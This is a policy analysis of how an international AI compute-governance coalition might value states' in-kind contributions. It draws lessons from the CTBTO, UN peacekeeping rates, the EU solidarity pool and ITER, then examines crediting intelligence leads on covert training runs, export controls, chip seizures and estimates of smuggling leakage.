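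The decision sets reference numbers of 21,000 relocations and €420 million, and treats all three types of help as equal. A state can meet its full share with either relocations or money, so one relocation counts the same as €20,000. The capacity key weights population and total GDP equally. Romania has about 4.3 percent of the participating countries' population but about 2 percent of their GDP, so its share is 3.1 percent.

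Germany's share is 21.7 percent, which it pledged to meet with 4,555 relocations or equivalent support. The Netherlands, with 5.2 percent, pledged €21.9 million instead. Lithuania owes about €2.3 million and pledged both 58 relocations, which count as €1.16 million, and €1.14 million in cash.

The €20,000 is not an estimate of what a relocation costs. Housing an asylum seeker surely costs more in Luxembourg than in Bulgaria, and the political difficulty of accepting one varies even more. A government will prefer to pay if it expects the expense and political difficulty of taking someone in to outweigh the €20,000, and will prefer relocation otherwise. Outside the four countries under pressure, sixteen states made pledges above zero. Seven offered only money, four offered only relocations or equivalent support, one offered only other help, and four offered combinations.

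Letting states choose like this keeps their total costs down, but the pool may get the wrong kind of help. If Cyprus lacks beds and every other state sends a cheque, the price of a relocation was set too low. An AI coalition that set a low price for lending chip engineers would likewise get plenty of cash but few engineers. It could raise the price until enough states offered engineers, but only if it didn't also treat the price as a measure of fairness.

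Even pledges to relocate asylum seekers don't guarantee that anyone will move. A contributing state can count asylum seekers who had already travelled there from one of the four countries between July 2024 and June 2025, if the two governments agree. The country where asylum seekers first arrived is often responsible for their claims, so a state that takes over a claim makes a real concession by giving up the chance to send the person back. But these asylum seekers had travelled before the pool existed, and the published pledges don't separate such cases from new relocations.

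Other forms of help are recorded in euros but have no price list. Latvia pledged €1.36 million of this help, almost exactly its share of €420 million when rounded to the nearest €20,000. It evidently started from what it owed, not from a list of equipment. This is fine for a pledge, but someone has to decide later how many border guards or fingerprint scanners make up €1.36 million.

The pledges also add up to much less than the pool. The four countries under pressure pledged their shares, but they don't have to deliver them if they use the pool. Four others, Czechia, Croatia, Austria and Poland, pledged nothing, because the rules for the first year let them adjust their pledges to their own migration problems. Estonia pledged about half its share on the same grounds, and Hungary and Slovakia made no pledge. The remaining pledges are worth about €254 million at the official price, or 60 percent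 of the €420 million pool.

Most of the gap comes from exemptions rather than refusals. The shares of all participating members add up to 100 percent, but nobody redistributes the share of a member that is excused. An AI coalition might want to excuse a port state already overwhelmed by smuggling, or a poor country with no chips. If so, it would have to raise everyone else's share in advance or plan for a smaller total.

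### Components for a fusion reactor

The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, contribute mostly in kind, by delivering components instead of cash. The European Union supplies about 45 percent of the construction effort, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States supply about 9 percent each.

Before the members started manufacturing, they divided the reactor into packages and valued each in a unit of account worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. A member that delivers a package earns its agreed value, whatever the member spends on it, in instalments as it reaches set milestones. For example, a country building a magnet valued at 50,000 units would get credit for 50,000 units whether it spent half the expected price or three times as much.

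The agreed values therefore protect the members from one another's cost overruns, which have been large. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American contribution had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006. Under ITER's rules, that increase fell mainly on American taxpayers. If ITER had credited actual spending, the increase would have entitled the United States to a larger share of the credit, and the other members would have disputed its invoices.

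An ITER member that builds its component cheaply keeps the whole saving, unlike under the CTBTO's approach. Fixing values in advance also means the members don't have to compare wages and exchange rates across seven economies. But it works only if they can describe each component precisely before anyone makes it. If the design changes later, the agreed value no longer matches the job, and the supplier has a good reason to demand more.

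Members also accepted some duplication so that their industries could learn. Six of the seven produced superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, although fewer suppliers would probably have been cheaper. A member that values the experience may accept a package that costs more to deliver than its agreed value. The same could happen with hardware for verifying AI chips, because a country that manufactured it would gain skills its own chip industry could use.

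### Which AI contributions could have a price

No AI treaty or published proposal contains a price list like these. The comparison in the table is an inference from the four schemes.

| Scheme | How the price is set | What earns the credit or payment | Similar AI contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO reduced assessment | Members approve an estimate, which caps the final cost | A certified station | Sensors at declared sites, a data centre for verification |
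| UN equipment rates | A working group revises rates using reported costs | Equipment that is present and works, and in future its use | Cargo scanners, lent engineers, laboratories that identify chips |
| EU solidarity pool | One relocation counts as €20,000 | Relocations, money or other help | A choice between money, staff and equipment |
| ITER | Members agree a value before manufacture | Milestones in making a component | Verification hardware built to a common design |

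The CTBTO's procedure would suit anything the coalition had already decided to buy, such as the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. If the coalition budgeted $200 million for the centre and a member offered to build it, the coalition could approve the estimate, wait until inspectors from both sides accepted the building, and then deduct the cost from the member's dues. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, though, few members pay dues that a credit could reduce.

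Standard rates would suit people and equipment that many states can supply, but the coalition would need to define the categories carefully. Suppose it credited $200,000 a year for any technical expert. A state that sent a nuclear or chemical inspector earning $130,000 would gain $70,000, while one that sent a senior AI engineer earning $500,000 would lose $300,000. The coalition would fill its posts with people who knew a lot about seals and cameras but little about training runs. Setting a separate rate for each skill would fix this, as the UN does for trucks and generators.

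Paying partly for readiness and partly for use could work for cargo scanners. A port state might earn half the rate for keeping a scanner in working order and the rest according to the number of containers it scans. The coalition would then need to exclude repeat scans of the same empty container and count only containers it had reason to suspect. A team that stands ready for challenge inspections is more like the UN's combat vehicles, since it has to be available at short notice but would ideally be needed rarely. It makes more sense to pay for such a team by the month and test it with exercises.

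All four schemes require someone to specify the contribution before the state supplies it and to check afterwards that it arrived. Scanners and routine hosting are easy to specify and check, though hosting earns no credit if it is a duty. A tip about a covert training run is much harder to price, because the coalition can't specify the site before it knows the site exists, and the service that found it may refuse to explain how.

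## Crediting intelligence on covert training runs

Intelligence on a covert training run would probably come in pieces, such as a satellite image of a new building with a lot of cooling equipment, data showing a large electrical load, shipping records for chips that never reached their declared buyer, an intercepted phone call, or a report from an engineer who worked there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on spotting secret data centres, which they think may be hard to detect. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. A trading state with good customs records could therefore supply a useful lead even if it had no satellites.

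An intelligence lead remains unconfirmed until someone visits the site. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) describes how national intelligence agencies find the first evidence of cheating and international inspectors, whom more governments regard as legitimate, confirm or disprove it. According to DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*, Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq from 2000 to 2003, favoured such cooperation because satellite images show roofs but not what happens under them.

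### Why a lead is hard to price

A coalition can't know what a lead is worth until inspectors have checked it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that selling any information runs into a similar problem, since buyers can't judge it until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. For intelligence services, showing why a lead is credible may also expose the person or the wiretap it came from.

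Several intelligence services may also hold the same lead. The Shapley value would split the credit among them, but the coalition first has to find out whether their reports are independent. Suppose it thinks a site has a 10 percent chance of hiding a prohibited cluster, and that a report of one is three times as likely if the cluster is there than if it isn't. One report raises the chance to 25 percent. Two independent reports raise it to 50 percent, but two reports from the same informant leave it at 25 percent. To find out whether the reports share an informant, the coalition would have to ask about sources, which services least want to discuss.

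An inspection that finds nothing also has value. If inspectors find a hidden cluster 90 percent of the time when one exists, a clean inspection lowers the estimated probability of a cluster from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Other members can then worry less and search elsewhere. But if the coalition credited the accuser for this reassurance, it would be rewarding a wrong lead.

An accuser may also submit a false lead to embarrass a rival, interrupt work at its data centres or let foreigners see inside them.

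### What nuclear inspectors do with intelligence

The IAEA has dealt with these problems for more than thirty years. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) traces the agency's use of outside information to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from inspectors. The agency began to look harder for undeclared activity and to use more outside information, most of it public but some of it from governments.

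Under the existing rules, intelligence supplements other sources. According to IAEA (2014), the overwhelming majority of the agency's information comes from states' declarations and the agency's own work. For each country, a group of staff evaluates everything relevant, including what third parties supply, and the agency asks the country for clarification where appropriate. Hibbs says governments degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes the pictures harder to authenticate.

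Intelligence sometimes leads to a real discovery. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium-enrichment plant at Fordow. Hibbs writes that the American revelation surprised Russia. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it realised that the plant had been discovered, and inspectors visited the next month. The lead was right, but it would have been hard to credit, because Iran's own declaration came first and American officials said they had known about the site for years. A scheme that credits confirmed leads would give a service the same credit whether it shared a lead at once or withheld it for three years.

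Iraq shows how bad intelligence can mislead inspectors. Between November 2002 and March 2003, Blix's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles made 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA made another 237 inspections for nuclear work. Blix later said his teams had checked around three dozen sites where British and American intelligence expected banned weapons, Arab News reports. In remarks the IAEA published in its bulletin, he said inspectors had found something at sites named by intelligence in only three cases: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. If both remarks refer to the same sites, about one lead in twelve produced anything, and none led to a stockpile of weapons.

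Some of the intelligence was fabricated. Several states gave the IAEA documents that pointed to a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency questioned both governments and compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's officials. The agency and outside experts concluded that the documents were forgeries. The agency also investigated aluminium tubes that some governments thought Iraq wanted for uranium centrifuges. Iraqi records showed that engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring imported rockets, and the agency judged a link to centrifuges unlikely. It reported both conclusions on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. The false leads took up inspectors' time, but they misled governments far more than inspectors.

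The inspectors also had too little information. The UN Security Council expected members to hand over anything relevant (IAEA, 2003), so sharing it was closer to a duty than a favour. But the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes repeated requests for information that inspectors could act on, and says that they received only a limited amount, despite an increase towards the end. Governments may have held back, or they may have had little to give because Iraq had no active programme to find. An outsider can't easily tell which, so a duty to share is very hard to enforce.

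Even all those visits didn't settle the matter. In his June 2003 *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that inspectors had found no evidence of continuing programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but that this did not prove there were no banned items. He added that it was equally wrong to conclude that items existed just because they were unaccounted for.

### Why states keep what they know

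The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied when governments disclose what they know about cheating. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but kept quiet.

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson explain such decisions as a trade-off. Exposing a violation brings an "incrimination benefit", such as diplomatic pressure on a rival, but also "adaptation costs", because the target learns how the service found out and changes its behaviour. After the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA's director warned that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

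When a government removes the sensitive details from a report before sharing it, what remains is often an unsupported claim from a party with an interest in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson think an international organisation can do better if it keeps secrets and has a reputation for impartial technical work. It receives the details in confidence, compares them with other evidence or sends inspectors, and then publishes only its conclusions.

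A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows why confidentiality may matter more than credit. Let *B* be the benefit of exposing the violation, *A* the harm if the target adapts, *q* the chance that it learns enough to do so, and *c* the credit. A state shares its lead if

*B* + *c* > *qA*.

Suppose *B* is 5 and *A* is 20. If the state has to publish its evidence, *q* is 1 and the credit must exceed 15. If it can instead take the evidence to an organisation with only a 10 percent chance of a leak, the expected harm is 2, which is less than *B*, so the state shares the lead without any credit.

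The evidence on the IAEA supports this. Carnegie and Carson found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) that stronger protection of intelligence at the agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. But the agency strengthened its protections after the Cold War, when much else about nuclear politics was changing, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully isolate their effect.

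Confidentiality doesn't make states impartial. Carnegie and Carson expect them to report on rivals and protect friends, and nobody else knows what a state has withheld. If exposing an ally had a "benefit" of −4 in the calculation above, the state would need a credit of more than 6 to report the ally, even with the confidential organisation. A coalition that relied only on American intelligence might therefore learn much more about China than about Britain.

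### Three ways to count leads

Suppose one service sends the coalition ten leads and another sends two. One lead from each turns out to be correct. A correct lead is worth 1 to the coalition, and each check subtracts 0.1 from the total. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | Service with ten leads | Service with two leads |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of 1 per report | 10 | 2 |
| Credit of 1 per confirmed lead | 1 | 1 |
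| Confirmed leads less the cost of checking | 0 | 0.8 |

Giving credit for every report is a bad idea. It gives the first service five times as much credit for the same number of discoveries, and it would have rewarded whoever passed on the Niger forgeries. Giving credit only for confirmed leads removes that reward, but a service can still send every rumour it hears, because the coalition has to do the checking.

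The third rule deducts the checks from the service's credit. The first service discovered something worth 1 but used up 1 in inspections, so the coalition gained nothing overall and gives no credit. The rule also encourages services to send only the leads that the coalition should want to check. If a lead has probability *p* of being right, its expected credit is *p* − 0.1, so a service gains by sending leads with more than a 10 percent chance of being right and holding back the rest.

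The result depends heavily on the value of a confirmed lead relative to the cost of an inspection. If the three finds in Iraq counted as confirmed leads from 36 sites, the credit would be 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 at these prices. But if a coalition valued a confirmed lead at $60 million and an inspection cost $600,000, the credit for the same record would be more than $158 million. A 1 percent chance of confirming a lead would then justify an inspection, and the third rule would differ little from the second. Since a missed training run could be catastrophic, this may well be the more realistic case, although frequent false alarms would wear out the patience of the countries that host inspectors.

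Negative credit might lead a cautious official to withhold useful leads. A lead with a 15 percent chance of being right is worth sending on average, but 85 percent of the time it lowers the service's credit by 0.1. If the coalition instead kept credit from falling below zero, a service already at zero could send bad leads without penalty.

The three rules also don't reward a service for clearing a suspicious building without an inspection, for example by showing that it is a refrigerated warehouse. The coalition could give credit for this, since it saves the 0.1 that a check would cost. But a service could then earn credit by falsely clearing an ally's secret data centre, unless inspectors still visited some cleared sites.

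### Rewarding honest probabilities

All three rules consider only whether a service sends a lead, but it would be more useful to know how sure the service is. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a method for encouraging weather forecasters to give honest answers. After the event, the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the square of the forecast's error. If the same method were applied to leads, a service that reports a probability *r* that a prohibited cluster exists would receive a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if inspectors find one and *r*² if they don't.

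If the service really believes the probability is *p*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what the service reports, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*. A service that believes there is a 30 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 30 percent and 0.57 if it reports 90 percent. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The coalition could give more credit to services with lower penalties.

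The rule works only if the service cares about nothing but its score. Suppose it also gains *gr* from reporting *r*, because a higher figure does more damage to a rival. Its best report is then *p* + *g*/2. With *p* at 10 percent and *g* at 0.4, it reports 30 percent. Making the penalties ten times as heavy would lower the report to 12 percent. But the credit at stake would then have to be large compared with the political value of an accusation, and it probably wouldn't be for rivals like the United States and China.

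Covert training runs would also, we hope, be rare, and a score means little after a handful of cases. If ten leads each have a 10 percent chance of being right, an honest service reports 10 percent for each, while an exaggerating one might report 30 percent. The exaggerator's expected penalty is higher, but it still does at least as well as the honest service whenever two or more leads prove right, which happens about 26 percent of the time. If inspectors check two leads a year, the coalition would wait five years for a comparison that favors the exaggerator or ends in a tie about one time in four.

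The coalition can score a forecast only if somebody inspects the site. An intelligence service that wants to protect an ally can put the chance of a covert run at 1 percent, so that inspectors never go there and the forecast is never scored. The coalition could inspect a random 5 percent of low-rated sites and multiply the penalties there by 20, which restores the expected penalty for lying. Services would then face occasional huge penalties, and hosts would have to accept inspections at sites that nobody claimed to suspect.

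The need for secrecy is also an obstacle. Members would want to see the scores before accepting them, but the scores would show a potential cheat which services are good at finding clusters, and where. A coalition could still use scoring privately to learn how much weight to give each service's warnings, which seems a better use for it than setting dues.

### The case for no credit at all

States already trade intelligence for other intelligence and for influence, so perhaps a coalition needn't pay for it. A government that supplies a lead helps to decide where inspectors go next. Carnegie and Carson treat access to sensitive information as a form of power, and argue that governments are reluctant to let international organisations collect their own intelligence partly because it would weaken governments' control. Countries have given the IAEA leads for decades without any reduction in their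 dues. If a state earned credit only for what it would not have done anyway, most American intelligence on Chinese data centres would earn none, because the United States would collect it with or without a treaty.

This argument is convincing for the largest powers, and withholding credit avoids adding a financial motive to the political ones for accusing a rival. The argument is weaker for a small state that finds one good lead in its shipping records. Such a state has little to trade regularly with big intelligence services, and it may fear retaliation from the country it names. Credit could be enough to persuade it to share the lead. Credit could in principle also persuade states to report on their friends, but the amount needed might be very large.

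A duty to report would further narrow what earns credit. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a party to report any training run it discovers that exceeds the limits. The same clause requires the party to halt the run, so it seems to cover only runs on the party's own territory. A lead on a run abroad could therefore still count as a contribution beyond that duty.

A coalition that refuses to pay for leads can still credit some support for intelligence work, because that support has an ordinary price. If a member buys commercial satellite images for the coalition or lends it an image analyst, the coalition can credit the cost whether or not the work uncovers anything.

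### A panel that certifies value in secret

A coalition that did want to credit leads could ask a small panel with security clearances to judge them and publish only the result. No AI treaty or published proposal contains such a panel. The idea is extrapolated from how the IAEA evaluates confidential information, and the panel would have to satisfy governments that distrust each other much more than most IAEA members do.

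To certify a confirmed lead, the panel might need only the location, the date the service supplied it and what the inspectors found, not the informant's name. An American service could therefore earn credit for a lead on a site in China without revealing its source to a Chinese panellist. The panel would struggle to tell independent leads from copied ones, though, so it might have to split the credit equally among all the services that named the site before the inspection and accept some unfairness.

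Publishing even a single number carries risks, because if a country's credit jumped in the year that inspectors found a hidden cluster, the cheat could guess who had supplied the lead. The panel could publish a total every five years, or combine the credit with the country's other contributions, but that would help less if only two or three services could have found the site. The information could also leak. A staff member at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but share information with it anyway. Suppliers can also leak information themselves. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document on Iran's alleged weapons work that officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked to it. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen and evaluated the document.

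Secrecy may have a benefit besides protecting sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules, because other countries learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. A published list of confirmed leads could have this effect, since each confirmed lead is a violation.

Governments would have to accept a number they can't check. Russia has complained for years about what its diplomats call "intelligence-driven" safeguards. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, a joint project of American and Russian experts, recommends that the agency's staff thoroughly describe the information behind their conclusions to its governing board and be ready to defend it in open discussion. That is reasonable when the agency accuses a country, because the country must be able to answer the evidence.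 A certificate of value involves no accusation, so members can accept seeing less of the evidence behind it. They would still pay higher dues if the panel was too generous, but a cap on the credit, like the CTBTO's limit of half a year's dues, would at least limit the cost of a mistake.

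## Export controls and chip seizures

A hidden cluster needs chips, and a coalition can keep them from a forbidden user by refusing to export them or by seizing them in transit. Export controls and seizures leave better records than intelligence work does, since governments publish licence rules and enforcement budgets, and customs officers can photograph what they seize. But the easiest figures to find are often poor measures of how much a state has helped.

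### How an export control works

A government first decides which products need an export licence, usually by setting a technical threshold such as a chip's processing power. A company applying for a licence names the buyer, end user and purpose. Officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Customs officers compare the cargo with the paperwork. Officials may later visit the buyer to check that the chips are still there, and if they aren't, investigators and prosecutors take over.

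Companies do much of the work of enforcing export controls. Under American rules, an exporter that notices warning signs in a deal must inquire further, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Since November 2026, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have also had to look into who owns their customers. The money companies spend on these checks doesn't appear in government budgets, so a count based on public accounts would miss it.

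The controls also don't show where chips end up, which is what a coalition most wants to know. They govern sales and don't verify final destinations, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for technology against chip trafficking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the American controls: that someone can check how a buyer uses the chips, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

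### Who can withhold or intercept chips

The United States has the strongest position because a few American companies lead the market for AI chips, and American law covers many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The law also binds foreign resellers. Taiwan controls chips, the Netherlands controls lithography machines, and South Korea controls memory. Japan makes other equipment for chip factories.

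Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States can't substantially slow China's progress without help from the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. Those allies take risks by helping. Washington persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key equipment in 2023, although some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared that Beijing would retaliate and that firms with many Chinese customers would suffer.

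Singapore and Malaysia matter mainly because chips pass through them. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips, Fortune (2025) reported. That year Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship powerful American AI chips. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at the country's main airport in June 2026 and another 30, worth $12.2 million, on 15 October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

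*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version of these controls, with common thresholds and limits on how many chips a buyer may have. National agencies would still issue or refuse licences, so their work would remain an in-kind contribution.

### American chip controls in late 2026

American export rules have both loosened and tightened within a year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In July, the bureau eased controls on the United Arab Emirates.

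On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that a Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery outside China (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

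The requirement dated from November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it into a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the bureau announced that it would not enforce that system, which left exporters unsure about the requirement. The guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

The November rule on remote access, which also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The rule exempts recommendation systems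 for online shops and social media.

Governments that tolerate evasion face consequences too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. Transit states therefore already have a reason to search cargo, mostly because they fear losing access to chips and markets. A coalition that credited these searches would also give them a reward for searching.

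### The cost of administration

Congress gave the whole bureau $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres 2026). The enforcement unit's share of the 2026 funding was $122 million. In the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, asked Congress to raise that to $301 million, expand the unit from 299 positions to 669, and increase the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. Kessler said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle.

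Auditors can check such figures, but someone has to decide how much of the total concerns AI, because the bureau also controls many unrelated goods. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. Most of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and the bureau used it mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office on communications supply chains. An AI coalition that credited the growth in the bureau's budget would have counted both as contributions to enforcing AI restraint.

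Fines also complicate how to credit enforcement spending. By Kessler's figures, the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The equipment maker Applied Materials recently settled for $252 million, and the chip design software company Cadence faced a penalty of $95 million. The Commerce Secretary told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of new enforcement agents (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). If so, the agents' net cost is zero, and a scheme that credits net costs would give the United States no credit for them.

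But fines fall when companies start to obey. The same agents would then cost more than they brought in, and the United States would earn more credit for them. Crediting gross costs would avoid these swings in credit, but the other members would be helping to pay for agents whose fines already covered their salaries. A standard rate per enforcement post, ignoring fines, seems the least bad choice because it treats a country the same whether or not its companies obey.

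### What would have been sold

Administering export controls costs little compared with the trade they can affect. Allen told Congress that NVIDIA's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, when it could legally sell two chips there that fell just below the limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China later imported almost $18 billion worth of another such chip, the H20, before the United States began to require licences for it in April 2025.

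Those sales happened. Forgone sales didn't, so any figure for them depends on a guess about a world without the control.

A company can guess how much it would have sold from its own orders and forecasts. In May 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the new licence requirement had kept it from shipping $2.5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter just ended, and that it expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. NVIDIA knows its customers better than any outsider, but it was also lobbying against the controls, and nobody else could check what its customers would have bought.

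Stock prices can be used to estimate a company's losses from export controls without relying on its word. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had added to its export control lists. They compared each supplier's share price movement in the days around the announcement with the movement predicted from the wider market. Suppliers lost about 2.5 percent of their value on average, or $130 billion altogether. This estimate is more believable than a seller's complaint because investors have their own money at stake. But share prices also reflect fears of Chinese retaliation and further controls, and they account for all future profits, so the drop doesn't measure a year's lost sales. The study also covers many products besides AI chips.

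Even if everyone agreed on what the buyer had ordered, the cost would depend on what happened next. Suppose a government blocks an order for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $10,000 to make. (The figures are invented.)

| What the coalition counts | Calculation | Forgone amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the blocked order | 100,000 × $30,000 | $3.0 billion |
| Profit on the blocked order | 100,000 × $20,000 | $2.0 billion |
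| Profit, if the seller finds other buyers for 80 percent of the chips at the same price | 20,000 × $20,000 | $0.4 billion |
| The same, if the buyer's own government would have stopped half the order | 10,000 × $20,000 | $0.2 billion |

The largest answer is fifteen times the smallest. The last row resembles what happened to the H20. The United States lifted its restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume. NVIDIA's forecast of $8 billion may have been about right for one quarter, but a coalition that kept crediting that amount every quarter would have credited the United States for sales that China was blocking. China's refusal may in turn have been a reaction to the American controls, but there is no way to rerun events without them to find out.

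The H200, a more powerful chip, provides another check. Washington allowed sales to China in December 2025, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. At $34,000 each, a rough price based on a large purchase of NVIDIA servers in Southeast Asia, they would be worth about $1.4 billion. Anyone who estimated the earlier ban's cost from NVIDIA's old sales would have expected several times that amount. American licence conditions also held sales down, so this doesn't show how many chips China would have bought in a free market.

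Several countries could also claim the same lost sale. An AI chip might have an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer and Korean memory. If all three countries claimed the full $30,000, the coalition would credit $90,000 for one chip. Splitting the price according to the value each country added would fix the double counting, but it would leave out the Netherlands, because ASML sold the lithography machine years before.

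### Domestic industry and rival suppliers

Export controls often benefit someone in the country that imposes them. The January rule, published in the Federal Register, caps a chip's shipments to China at half the amount that American customers receive, and bars the seller from diverting factory capacity away from chips for users in the United States. When chips are in short supply, a chip that China doesn't get may go to an American AI company instead. The chipmaker then loses little and the American company gains, so a claim for lost sales would overstate the country's sacrifice.

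China could similarly present its restrictions on the H20 as restraint, since they reduced its access to computing power. But they also sent Chinese buyers to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This private benefit is real but hard to subtract from China's contribution, as it is with monitoring stations that also warn of tsunamis.

The value of forgone sales also doesn't depend on whether the control worked. Suppose two states each refuse to sell a $100 million machine to a forbidden user. No other company can make the first machine, but a supplier outside the coalition sells the user a good substitute for the second. Both states give up $100 million in sales, but only the first refusal leaves the user without a comparable machine.

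Substitutes for NVIDIA's AI chips were scarce in China for some time. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while about a million NVIDIA chips legally reached China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If the United States had blocked all those NVIDIA chips, Huawei couldn't have come close to replacing them that year. But each blocked sale gives Huawei a customer and a reason to expand. A control may therefore achieve less each year while the companies it binds keep losing sales, so a credit based on those losses would stay high as the benefit shrank.

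Forgone sales therefore seem a poor basis for annual credit. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires every party to impose export controls anyway, so a state that does so is only meeting its obligations. The unequal burden is still a fair complaint, and Park thinks the United States should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. A coalition could negotiate a fixed payment with a country such as the Netherlands when it joins and review the amount every few years, so that the payment doesn't rise each time a company announces a larger loss.

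### Why fewer seizures can mean better enforcement

The number of chips a port state seizes doesn't show what share of smuggled chips it catches. Malaysia's two reported seizures were useful and total 102 servers, but that could be most of what passed through or almost none of it.

Suppose smugglers send 100 chips through a port in one year and customs officers catch 30 percent. The officers then double their catch rate, and most smugglers give up.

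| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled | 100 | 20 |
| Share caught | 30% | 60% |
| Chips seized | 30 | 12 |
| Chips that get through | 70 | 8 |

Seizures fall by 60 percent, while the number of chips that get through falls by almost 90 percent. If the coalition gives credit for each seized chip, the port loses 60 percent of its credit that year, even though it has stopped most of the smuggling. It would earn more credit by keeping the old catch rate and letting smuggling grow.

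The same 12 seizures could also come from a disaster. If smugglers sent 120 chips and customs caught 10 percent, the port would again seize 12, but 108 would get through. To tell the cases apart, the coalition needs the share caught, *s*. The number of chips that get through is then

seizures × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

For 12 seizures this gives 8 when *s* is 60 percent and 108 when it is 10 percent.

Results at one port can mislead even when the coalition knows the catch rate. If the 80 chips that stopped coming went through a neighbouring port that catches only 10 percent, 72 of them got through. With the 8 that got through the first port, the total is 80, which is worse than the original 70. A coalition has to measure leakage, the number of controlled chips that reach forbidden users, across all routes.

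Criminal cases have the same weakness as seizures, and they come late. *5G CATS* reports that American prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over alleged shipments that began in October 2022. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging the diversion of more than $300 million worth of servers. The size of such a case reflects how much got past the controls as well as how well investigators worked, so credit based on its value would reward a country for failing to notice the diversion sooner.

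### Estimating leakage

Epoch AI's median estimate was that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Epoch gave a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

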